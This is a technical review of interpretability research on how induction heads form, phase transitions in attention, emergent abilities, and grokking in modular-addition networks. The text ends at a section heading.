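Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens of English web text. They varied the batch size B, the number of sequences in each update, and the context size C, the number of tokens in each sequence. With six Pythia models added, they had 35 models of 50 million to 7 billion weights. For each one they followed the highest prefix-matching score of any head, fitted three straight lines to the curve, and took the first corner as the moment of formation. The number of updates before that moment was roughly

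U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62), with T = e^13.26 ≈ 574,000

With B = 16 and C = 1,024, B^0.37 is about 2.8 and C^0.62 is about 73.5, so the formula gives 574,000/205, or about 2,800 updates. Each update contains 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so the heads should form after about 46 million tokens. In three runs with different random seeds, the heads formed after about 3,200 updates on average.

Model size made no significant difference. Its estimated exponent was −0.003, though within the margin of error, a model a hundred times larger could form its heads nearly twice as early or as late. According to the formula, larger batches and contexts reduce the number of updates needed but increase the number of tokens, which helps explain why earlier estimates ranged from 64 million to 3 billion tokens.

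The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because converting updates to tokens multiplies both numbers by B × C, which ranges from about 500 to 2 million across the models. In a stricter test, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 80% of the models and predicted the number of updates for the rest. It explained between 77% and 93% of the variation, which is still impressive for a formula based on two settings chosen before training starts.

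Forming the heads sooner does not always produce a better model. With a fixed amount of text, increasing the batch size up to 64 made the heads form earlier and lowered the final loss. Above 64, the heads still formed slightly earlier, but the final loss rose.

### What repetition in the data changes

An induction head is useful only if pairs of tokens recur. Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of training passages that contained a repeated pair while keeping B and C fixed. With too little repetition, the heads did not form. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply once it began to rise. Heads also tended to form sooner with more repetition, but the correlation (−0.64) was not significant. It came from only a handful of runs, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

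They then trained 60 models on artificial text to find out how much repetition is enough for induction heads to form. They varied how often a token had already appeared in the passage, and how often a repeated token was followed by the same token as last time. When 10% of tokens were repeats, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 20% of the time or less. If it followed only 10% of the time, they never formed, however common the repeats were. These thresholds don't transfer directly to real text. In 64-token passages of the web text, the same token followed only about 7% of the time on average, yet models trained on such passages developed induction heads. Perhaps a minority of very repetitive passages is enough.

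The timing also doesn't seem to depend on special data arriving at the right moment. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the training examples that contributed most to induction heads were spread evenly over training, with no cluster around the abrupt change. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the period when the heads normally form. The researchers conclude that the heads form once training reaches a critical number of tokens. Aoyama and colleagues' results rule out a single number for all models, but both derivations predict a long, steady build-up before a sudden change.

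### Does a longer context delay induction heads?

In real text, according to the fitted formula, doubling the context reduces the number of updates before the heads form by 35%, but the derivations predict that it increases the number of updates. The number of tokens before the heads form still rises by 30% under the formula, because each update contains twice as many tokens.

The roughly quadratic growth in formation time probably doesn't come from simplifying the network. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary small transformers, with MLPs, on nearly the same recall task. Formation time grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, close to the square that Muşat and colleagues derived. Zucchet's group suggests the exponent is so high because the model has to learn two attention patterns together.

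| Study | Training data | Updates until formation grow as | Effect of doubling the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muşat and colleagues | Recall task | N² | 4 times as many |
| Zucchet and colleagues | Recall task | N^2.25 | 4.8 times as many |
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains, predicting every symbol | 2N/(log N)² | 1.6 times as many (from 256 to 512) |
| Aoyama and colleagues | Web text | C^−0.62 | 0.65 times as many |

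The main difference is that a longer sequence adds more predictions in language modelling, whereas in the recall task it adds only wrong answers, and the model still makes one scored prediction per sequence. A language-modelling sequence of 1,024 tokens provides about a thousand predictions, so with a longer context, each update uses more predictions and has a less noisy gradient. Muşat and colleagues' derivation already averages over all possible data, so it can't include this benefit, and batch size doesn't appear in their law for the same reason.

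Longer stretches of real text also contain more repetition. In the web text, about 17% of tokens in a 64-token passage had already appeared in it, and 46% in a 1,024-token passage. Zucchet and colleagues found that repeating the relevant item within the context made induction heads form up to four times sooner. In a simpler model that they could analyse mathematically, doubling the number of repeats cancelled the delay from doubling the length.

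Aoyama and colleagues attribute the earlier formation mainly to the number of tokens in each update. But the exponent is 0.62 for context and 0.37 for batch size, so doubling the context helps more than doubling the batch, even though both double the tokens. Longer contexts must therefore help in some other way too. Repetition is the obvious candidate, although its effect on timing was not significant in their experiment.

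The benefit of longer contexts may also run out. At a batch size of 16, going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the average number of updates from about 3,200 to 2,900, a fall of 11% where the formula predicts 35%. At a batch size of 128, the heads seemed to form later again at the longest contexts, up to 4,096 tokens. Aoyama and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the gains from extra tokens and repetition level off while the right match keeps getting harder to find. If so, the delay that the derivations predict also occurs with real text, and the formula holds only for contexts short enough that the gains outweigh the delay.

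## Is the sudden appearance of a circuit a phase transition?

Machine learning researchers often call the appearance of induction heads a phase transition. Aoyama and colleagues use the term for any abrupt change in a behaviour or a metric. Physicists use it more narrowly, for a change that comes with a theory of where it must happen and whether any warning signs precede it. One group has derived such a theory for half of the induction circuit in a very small network.

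### Order parameters and two kinds of transition

When iron cools below about 770 °C, it becomes magnetic. Temperature here is the control parameter, the quantity an experimenter varies. The strength of the magnetisation is the order parameter, a single number that summarises the state of a large system and shows which phase it is in.

To work out the state, physicists write down a function S of the order parameter c and look for its lowest point. Values of c with a lower S are more probable:

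p(c) ∝ exp(−Λ S(c))

where Λ is a number that grows with the size of the system. Two simple choices of S show the two main kinds of transition. The first is

S = a·c² + c⁴

where a is the control parameter. If a is positive, both terms rise on either side of zero, so the minimum is at c = 0. If a is negative, S first falls and then rises again, and the minima are at c = ±√(−a/2). At a = −0.02 they are at ±0.1, and at a = −0.5 they are at ±0.5. The order parameter leaves zero continuously, but its graph bends sharply at a = 0. This is a second-order transition. It gives some warning, because S is almost flat around zero just before the transition and c fluctuates more and more widely.

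The second function is

S = a·c² − 2c⁴ + c⁶

At a = 1 this equals c²(1 − c²)², which is zero at c = 0 and c = ±1 and positive everywhere else, so there are three equally deep minima. The minimum at zero is the deepest when a is slightly above 1, and the outer two are the deepest when a is slightly below 1. As a falls past 1, the deepest minimum therefore jumps from c = 0 to c = 1 or −1 without passing through the values in between, which makes this a first-order transition. The minimum at zero doesn't vanish until a reaches 0, so a system can stay there after the transition point, as very pure water can stay liquid below freezing.

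Both transitions are perfectly sharp only when Λ is infinite. At a = 0.9 in the second example, the outer minima are deeper than the one at zero by about 0.10. The probability density at the outer minima is only 2.8 times as high as at zero when Λ = 10, but about 28,000 times as high when Λ = 100. A small system therefore changes gradually, and a steep curve at a single size does not establish a transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) raises this objection to loose talk of phase transitions in grokking, where a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. It proposes measuring the change at several sizes.

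A crossover is a rapid change that stays smooth however large the system is. Subtracting a small term, 0.01c, from the first function produces a crossover. The minimum is then at c = 0.005 when a = 1 and at about c = 0.14 when a = 0. It moves quickly in that region, but it was never exactly at zero, so there is no point at which it leaves zero.

### A copying head simple enough to solve

In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues derive a function S for the previous-token head, the first half of the induction circuit. Their training data are random sequences of 25 symbols from an alphabet of five. At each position the network must output the previous symbol, wrapping around to the last symbol at the first position. Because the symbols are random, the head has to use position to select the right one. The network has one layer, with one attention head and no MLP. The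 control parameter is the number of training sequences.

They start from the posterior over the weights. Many settings of the weights produce the same attention pattern, which here is a table of 25 × 25 numbers recording how strongly each position attends to each other one. For any given pattern, they add up the posterior probability of all the weights that produce it. This is called integrating out the weights, and they do it in stages:

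1. They average over the random vectors that represent symbols and positions. In a very wide network, the similarities between these vectors settle at fixed values.
2. They average over the matrix that compares queries with keys. This gives the probability of each attention pattern before the network has seen any data.
3. They average over the output matrix, which gives the probability of the correct answers for each attention pattern.

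The posterior probability of a pattern G is then proportional to exp(−S(G)), with

S(G) = prior cost of G + data cost of G

The prior penalty is low for weak, simple patterns, which random weights produce easily. The data penalty is low for patterns that let the network predict the right symbols. As the training set grows, the data penalty counts for more and eventually replaces the prior penalty as the main factor in which pattern is most probable.

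S still depends on 625 numbers. The symmetry of the task under reordering of positions suggests that only two patterns matter, so Lavie and colleagues write

G = c(uniform) · U + c(copy) · K

where U attends equally to every position and K attends only to the previous one. The two coefficients are the order parameters. The researchers assumed this form and then tested it against real networks, where it captured almost all of the attention pattern. The exception was a group of linear-attention networks near the change to copying, and even there it captured more than 80%.

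### Linear and softmax attention change differently

Ordinary transformers pass their attention scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one. Theorists often instead study linear attention, which uses the scores directly and is easier to analyse. Lavie and colleagues solved both versions.

In linear attention, both coefficients are zero when there are very few training sequences, so the head contributes nothing. According to the calculation, c(uniform) moves continuously away from zero at about 23 sequences, in a second-order transition. The head then averages over the whole sequence, as in the single-token stage of the Markov-chain experiments. Copying becomes favourable at around 322 sequences and gradually replaces averaging as the data increase.

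The change to copying is a crossover. S contains terms that multiply the two coefficients, so a nonzero c(uniform) tilts S in the copying direction, much as the 0.01c term tilted the first example. c(copy) is therefore slightly nonzero for some time before copying starts to grow quickly.

With softmax, the head can't switch itself off, because its attention has to add up to one. Its default is to give each of the 25 positions 4%. This leaves one order parameter, which is equivalent to the share s that goes to the previous position. The prior cost of s is proportional to

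[log(24s/(1 − s))]²

which is 0 at a share of 4%, about 10 at 50% and about 29 at 90%. The benefit to the predictions rises slowly at first, because the other 24 symbols drown out the right one, then steeply, and then levels off. Combining the cost and the benefit gives S two dips, one close to uniform attention and one at strong copying. Below about 300 training sequences the first is deeper, and above that the second is. The favoured share jumps from one to the other, and the loss drops abruptly with it. This is a first-order transition like the one in the second example.

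The number of sequences needed for copying also grows with their length L, as L^1.5 with linear attention and as L(log L)^2 with softmax attention, so softmax needs less data when sequences are very long.

To check the theory, Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 14 training-set sizes, from 1 to 800 sequences. They used Adam, a standard optimiser, and then a sampling method that adds random noise to each gradient step so that, given enough time, weight settings occur in proportion to their posterior probability. The results from both methods closely matched the calculated curves. The main unresolved question is where the second-order transition occurs. The paper's description of the experiments places it at about 100 sequences, but its plots show uniform attention already established by then.

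Two details weaken the check a little. The researchers left out some linear networks that got stuck at a higher loss when trained with Adam, though they chose which to exclude by loss, not by whether the order parameters agreed with the theory. They also started the sampling from the solutions Adam had found. In principle the starting point makes no difference, but near a first-order transition a sampler can stay in one dip for a very long time, so the two methods are not fully independent. The theory also does not guarantee that an ordinary optimiser will reach the deepest minimum, although every softmax run did.

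### A transition in data, not in training time

Each point on these curves is a separate network that the researchers trained until it stopped improving. The curves therefore show how the final attention pattern depends on the amount of data, not how one network changes during training, which is what Olsson and colleagues saw when induction heads appeared.

The sudden appearance of a circuit need not coincide with a phase transition. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) treats changes during training and changes in the posterior as separate phenomena, and examines whether the changes seen in training have counterparts in the posterior as the amount of data increases. The N² law for formation time doesn't show that the appearance is a phase transition, because a crossover could follow an equally exact law, as Lavie and colleagues point out.

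This limits one of their more worrying conclusions. In a first-order transition the order parameter may show no change before a jump, so they argue that the onset of copying is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". That applies to someone who trains networks on larger and larger datasets and watches only the attention pattern. But their formula predicts the threshold from the sequence length, the alphabet size and the network's settings. Someone following a single training run might also see a gradual build-up, like the ones in the derivations of formation time.

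The setting is narrow in other ways too. The network receives the correct symbol for every position, whereas a language model isn't directly trained to copy the previous token, and copying helps it only if a later head uses the copy. The symbols are all equally common and independent of one another, unlike words. The network has no second layer, and the researchers don't know whether adding one would change the type of transition. The theory also assumes an infinitely wide network, which the experiments approximated with a width of 10,000 for sequences of just 25 symbols. The sequence length times a scale factor of 30, or 750, served as Λ, which is large enough for a fairly sharp jump.

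*A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model* (2024) describes another attention model with a transition that theorists can calculate, between attending to tokens by position and attending to them by content. But *Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (2026), which looked for first-order transitions in the posteriors of other neural networks, found no evidence of one on the architectures and tasks tested. The researchers estimated how probable each level of the loss was, since a first-order transition would produce two peaks with a valley between them.

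### Could the jump come from the scoring?

A separate argument about sudden changes concerns the size of models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed most of these leaps to all-or-nothing scores. For an answer of k tokens, each right with probability p,

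accuracy ≈ p^k = exp(−k × loss per token)

The formula treats the tokens as independent, which they aren't, but it turns a smoothly falling loss into curves shaped like the published ones.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden gains in ability come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When only exact answers counted, the models seemed to acquire these skills suddenly as they got larger. When the researchers scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make the answer right, the improvement was steady. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on exact answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores. The researchers also deliberately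 produced a new "emergent" ability in small networks that reconstruct images by choosing a strict enough score.

Schaeffer and colleagues made some leaps disappear by using the Brier score, a smooth measure that adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each option, so lower is better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replies that this score can improve when a model has learned nothing relevant. Suppose each of four options is correct equally often. A model that always puts all its confidence in the first option averages 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% averages a much better 0.75, even though neither uses the question.

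In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied how much results depend on the random seed. They trained small transformers to add numbers, using hundreds of seeds, and tested them on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of successes and one of failures. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on the loss. However, the share of successful runs rose gradually with size. Training only one model at each size may therefore show a sudden jump in performance even when the chance of success improves steadily. The researchers found similar clusters when they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a language model with half a billion weights and retrained it 80 times, partly on multiple-choice questions.

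*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia language models with 14 to 410 million weights during training, using ten random seeds for each size. On one task, continuing a repeated list of numbers, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, typically 1,000 steps apart. In the same interval, some heads went from nearly uniform attention to previous-token and copying patterns. The researchers then replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads in the earlier checkpoint with those from the later one. This recovered most of the improvement, so the model already had most of what it needed except the right attention. The jump came at different times for different seeds, and in some of the smaller models it never came.

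Baherwani and colleagues present this as an answer to Schaeffer and colleagues, because probability is a continuous measure. It is a good answer to the charge that an all-or-nothing score caused the jump, but probability can also make a gradual change look sudden. If a model is choosing between two tokens and the difference between their raw scores rises steadily from −5 to 5, the probability of the right one rises from under 1% to over 99%, mostly in the middle. The experiment with the attention patterns is stronger evidence, because it shows that something in the network changed and identifies it. The tasks were simple, though, and all the models had fewer than a billion weights.

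An order parameter avoids the original objection because researchers measure it in the network's attention, without marking answers right or wrong. In the copying model, it is also a linear function of the share of attention on the previous position, so the choice of scale can't have created the jump. A true discontinuity would survive a change of scale anyway. If the share of attention jumps, so do its square and its logarithm. But a finite network has no true discontinuities, only steep changes, which another scale can flatten. To call a steep change a phase transition, researchers need either a theory of what happens as the network grows or measurements at several sizes.

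Even a genuine jump in an order parameter wouldn't show that a useful ability jumps with it. Few-shot learning, for example, started on much the same schedule when Şahin and colleagues suppressed copying. In the copying model, the theory shows that the posterior concentrates on particular values of the order parameters. The prefix-matching score of a language model's heads, by contrast, is a summary that researchers chose for convenience, and no function S is known for it. The abrupt appearance of induction heads in language models therefore may or may not be a phase transition.

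## What does a fully reverse-engineered network reveal about its training?

Researchers know nearly the whole algorithm that small networks use for modular addition, whereas in language models they can identify an induction head but can't explain most of what surrounds it. The small networks also show grokking, a late jump from memorising training examples to getting new ones right. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported this jump in networks trained on small artificial datasets, and found that networks needed more training to generalise when the datasets were smaller.

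Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p, as on a clock face, where p is 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. They trained on 30% of them, about 3,830 pairs, and tested on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the test pairs until around epoch 10,000, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. (An epoch is one pass through the training data, and here each pass was a single update.)

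### Addition as rotation

The network represents a number a as a point on a circle at the angle 2πka/p. The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. The point's coordinates are the cosine and sine of the angle, and two school identities turn the coordinates for a and b into those for a + b:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

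sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The attention heads and the MLP compute approximations of these products. The output layer then applies the same kind of identity to compare the result with every possible answer c:

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because p is prime, that happens only when c is the remainder when a + b is divided by p.

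When p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, the sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. With k = 1, the answer 2 scores 1 and its neighbour 3 scores 0.62. With k = 2, 2 still scores 1 but 3 scores −0.22. If the network adds the two frequencies together, the right answer gets a total score of 2 and 3 gets 0.40, and no wrong answer scores higher than that. Extra frequencies matter more when p is large, because modulo 113 any single frequency gives some wrong answer a score of 0.998.

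The network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines, one at each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in its output scores. Removing any one of these frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Blocking the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of these frequencies out of the MLP raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers. Calling the network "fully" reverse-engineered is a slight exaggeration, since single-frequency formulas described only 433 of the 512 neurons well, but replacing those 433 with their formulas left the accuracy unchanged.

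### Progress beneath a flat test curve

A progress measure is a quantity that improves smoothly before an abrupt change in performance and is causally linked to it. Nanda and colleagues built two from their ablations:

restricted loss = loss when the output keeps only the key frequencies

excluded loss = loss on the training pairs when the output keeps everything except the key frequencies

The addition circuit can't work without its five frequencies. There is no reason to expect memorised answers to line up with those frequencies, so removing them should do little harm to those answers. A low excluded loss is therefore a sign of memorisation, and a low restricted loss is a sign that the circuit works.

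| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The ordinary curves show almost nothing for 8,000 epochs, while the network gradually switches from memorisation to a circuit for answering the training questions. Test loss stays high during this time because the memorised material still interferes with the answers to new pairs. Performance improves suddenly when that material disappears, after the circuit has largely formed. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain this sudden improvement, because test loss is continuous and also drops suddenly.

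Nanda and colleagues attribute the cleanup to weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each update. The circuit produces the right answers with smaller weights than memorisation requires, so once it works, weight decay removes the weights used for memorisation. Grokking took much longer with less weight decay, and did not happen without weight decay or other regularisation. With enough training data, training and test loss fell together, without a delay.

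The boundaries between these phases vary between networks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a two-layer network without attention to add modulo 23 on 75% of the pairs. All the frequencies grew while the network memorised the training pairs, so the memorising solution was a noisy version of the final one. Its weights also kept growing as the test loss fell, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' transformer the weights shrank throughout circuit formation.

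### Why training arrives at these frequencies

Reverse engineering shows that the network uses waves, but many other solutions would fit the same data. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives the waves from a general principle, margin maximization. The margin is the smallest gap, across all input pairs, between the score of the right answer and the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer. An earlier theorem shows that, under a very weak penalty on large weights, the best solution approaches the one with the largest margin for its total weight.

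They studied networks with one hidden layer, in which each neuron adds a number u(a) for the first input to a number v(b) for the second, squares the sum and multiplies it by an output weight w(c). Averaged over all pairs and wrong answers, a neuron's contribution to the margin is proportional to

the sum over frequencies j of û(j) · v̂(j) · ŵ(−j)

where û(j) is the strength of frequency j in u, and similarly for v and w. The penalty limits the sum of the squared strengths. If a neuron divides this budget equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to 0.71 of what it would be with one. Each product of three falls to 0.35, and the two together come to only 0.71. A neuron therefore contributes most when it puts everything into a single frequency.

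The theorem also requires at least one neuron for every frequency. In the example with p = 7, using all three possible frequencies gives every wrong answer a score of −0.5 and the right one a score of 3. There are 56 frequencies modulo 113, but the transformer used five. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, traced this difference to the architecture. Networks with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number used all the frequencies, as Morwani and colleagues predict. Adding a second hidden layer or a trainable representation of the inputs reduced the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

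They do show that a handful is enough. If a network adds m frequencies chosen at random, then with probability at least ρ the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 5.2, so six frequencies suffice. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of n.

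Training also doesn't necessarily reach a solution that has the largest margin. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) similarly points out that gradient descent need not discover a Fourier solution (one built from waves) just because one exists. Two groups have followed the training itself, under simplifying assumptions.

In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) analyse two-layer networks whose weights start very small. At first, all the neurons are dormant, too weak to affect the output. Each one turns towards the pattern that best matches the remaining error. On modular addition, a neuron's growth rate is proportional to the square of its size, so it stays tiny for a long time and then grows rapidly. The loss drops, the error changes, and the remaining dormant neurons turn towards the next pattern. The loss therefore falls in steps, even though the equations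 contain no discontinuities.

The order of the steps depends on how the researcher encodes the numbers. Kunin and colleagues encoded each number as a shifted copy of one fixed wave pattern, and they show that the network learns the frequencies in that pattern from strongest to weakest. The wait for each frequency has a lower bound proportional to one over the cube of the frequency's strength, so halving the strength makes the bound eight times longer. In one experiment with p = 20, the pattern contained frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned them in that order, and the corresponding drops in the loss, according to the theory, are 5, 1.25 and 0.31.

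The usual encoding, a separate input for each number, contains every frequency at equal strength, so this rule doesn't determine which comes first. He and colleagues show that the random starting weights determine this instead. Each neuron starts with a mixture of all frequencies, and each frequency has some mismatch between its phase in the neuron's input weights and its phase in the output weights. A frequency grows faster if it starts stronger and with less mismatch. The leading frequency pulls ahead rapidly until it dominates the neuron. The proof covers neurons that square their input, small starting weights and early training on all the pairs.

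### What sets the delay

These derivations don't explain why generalisation comes so late, because they assume training on every possible pair, which leaves no new pairs to generalise to. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) similarly criticises circuit studies for describing the representation after generalisation without explaining the delay.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma et al., 2023) describes a competition between a memorising circuit and an addition circuit. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores for the right answers with small weights. The memorising circuit becomes less efficient with every example it has to store, while the addition circuit's efficiency doesn't depend on the number of examples. Above a critical amount of data, the addition circuit is more efficient, and weight decay gradually shifts the network towards it. The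 network generalises late because it learns to memorise faster than it learns to add.

The researchers confirmed predictions they had drawn from this account. A network that has grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on a dataset below the critical size. It did, and test accuracy fell sharply around that size. The final accuracy did not depend on the strength of the weight decay. Near the critical size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient, some networks generalised late and only partially.

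Other researchers, including Kumar and colleagues in 2024, attribute the delay to slow feature learning. A network can often fit its training data by adjusting how it combines the nearly random features it started with. It changes the features themselves only later, and it needs the changed features to handle new examples. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) lists several things that can produce this delay, including the scale of the network's outputs, the size of the dataset, and how well the initial features suit the task.

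*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) connects grokking to a first-order transition, in which the favoured state jumps from one minimum to another. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes the two minima in that theory as memorisation and generalisation. The long plateau could then be the time the network spends in the memorising minimum after the generalising one has become deeper. But the plateau's length depends on how training gets from one minimum to the other, which their depths don't determine.

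These explanations overlap. The memorising circuit, the solution built on the initial features and the first minimum could all describe the same early state. The explanations differ in how much they depend on weight decay and on circuits. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple statistical model that can grok without weight decay. Even when this model has almost learned the useful feature, leftover irrelevant contributions can limit its test accuracy, much as memorised material does before the cleanup.

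Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay without referring to circuits. Training loss is typically L-shaped when plotted against the total size of the weights, and test loss is U-shaped. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit the training data well before its weights shrink to the size at which it generalises. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, text and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed grokking in linear regression, which has no hidden layers and so no circuits in the usual sense. A general theory of grokking therefore can't rest on the addition circuit. We can still use the circuit to identify what the transformer was slowly learning, while the general theories address why it learned this more slowly than it memorised the training data.

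### Clocks and pizzas

Different networks also solve the same task in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. Those with ordinary attention multiplied coordinates, the method Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. Networks whose attention was fixed to weight every position equally used another method, the pizza algorithm.

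A pizza network also places a and b on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. If their angles are x and y, the coordinates of the midpoint are

cos((x − y)/2) · [cos((x + y)/2), sin((x + y)/2)]

The direction of the midpoint gives half the angle of the sum, and the MLP doubles it. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from its neurons, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The scores are

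clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. For the earlier example, 3 + 6 modulo 7, the factor is only 0.22 for k = 1 but 0.90 for k = 2, so a sum that is hard to read on one circle can be easier to read on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%. On individual circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula explained 75%.

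They also trained networks with mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. Networks with more ordinary attention tended to learn the clock, and wider networks needed more of it before they switched. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy, so checking their answers could not have distinguished them. Many networks fitted neither description neatly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones, met the researchers' strict test for arranging numbers in circles.

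He and colleagues found a weakness like the pizza's in their two-layer network, where the extra factor is squared. A standard identity gives

cos²((x − y)/2) · cos(x + y − z) = ½ cos(x + y − z) + ¼ cos(2x − z) + ¼ cos(2y − z)

where z is the angle of the candidate answer. Besides supporting a + b, the network gives half as much support to each of a + a and b + b. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the right answer is 2 and the false peaks are at 6 and 5. If every frequency is equally represented and the phases are evenly spread, the other errors cancel out and the right answer wins.

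McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock, the pizza and the simpler networks are all versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In a network, the neurons of each frequency respond to a set of answers that look alike at that frequency, and only the right answer belongs to all the sets. The sets are approximate, so the method works even when p is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by.

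To test this, they trained networks of one to four layers and replaced the neurons with simple sine waves. This generally preserved accuracy, although deeper layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. The shared description is convincing but loose, since almost any network that narrows down the answer with several periodic signals would fit it. Clock and pizza networks are still vulnerable to errors on different inputs. A theory of training might therefore predict the shared algorithm from the task alone, but it would need architectural details to predict which version appears.

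### Could the progress measures have come before the circuit?

Researchers need the list of key frequencies to compute restricted and excluded loss. Nanda and colleagues took it from the finished network and applied it to earlier checkpoints. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive progress measures this way. The list also doesn't carry over to other runs, because different starting weights can lead to different frequencies.

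Knowing the general algorithm helps a little with new runs. A researcher who expects the network to use waves can track how far its weights concentrate on a few frequencies without knowing which ones. Nanda and colleagues did this, but their measure of concentration rose sharply only during the cleanup, when the test loss was already falling. The result from He and colleagues suggests that researchers could predict each neuron's frequency from its starting weights. However, their network used every frequency, so the result doesn't show which five frequencies a transformer will keep.

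Some measures require no knowledge of the circuit. One is the total size of the weights, which fell smoothly while the transformer was forming its circuit. But in He and colleagues' network the weights were growing when generalisation began, so the same measure would have been misleading there. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* mentions researchers who tracked grokking by how the network's parts share information, or by how well they could compress the network. These measures could show that something is changing inside a network, but not that it is learning to add by rotation.

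Researchers can also derive a progress measure from a theory of training, before anyone has examined a trained network. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), the idea of a progress measure comes from 2022 work by Barak and colleagues on sparse parities, a task in which a network must determine whether a few relevant bits in a longer string contain an odd or even number of ones. They proved that training would amplify a certain mechanism and designed their measure around it. For modular addition, by contrast, the reverse engineering came first, and the theories that explain the waves came later.

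Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures can't predict when the abrupt change will happen. At epoch 5,000, someone who already knew the five frequencies could have seen the circuit forming, but could not have predicted that test accuracy would jump around epoch 10,000.

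## Can the shape of the loss reveal a network's circuits?

Restricted and excluded loss track the addition circuit well, but researchers can compute them only once they know the circuit. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory suggests a measure that doesn't require this knowledge. The theory deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. It relates how freely the weights can vary near a solution to that solution's posterior probability. A new circuit might reduce this freedom, because the network would then depend on weights that made no difference before. If so, researchers could detect the circuit from the loss alone.

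### Volume instead of the number of weights

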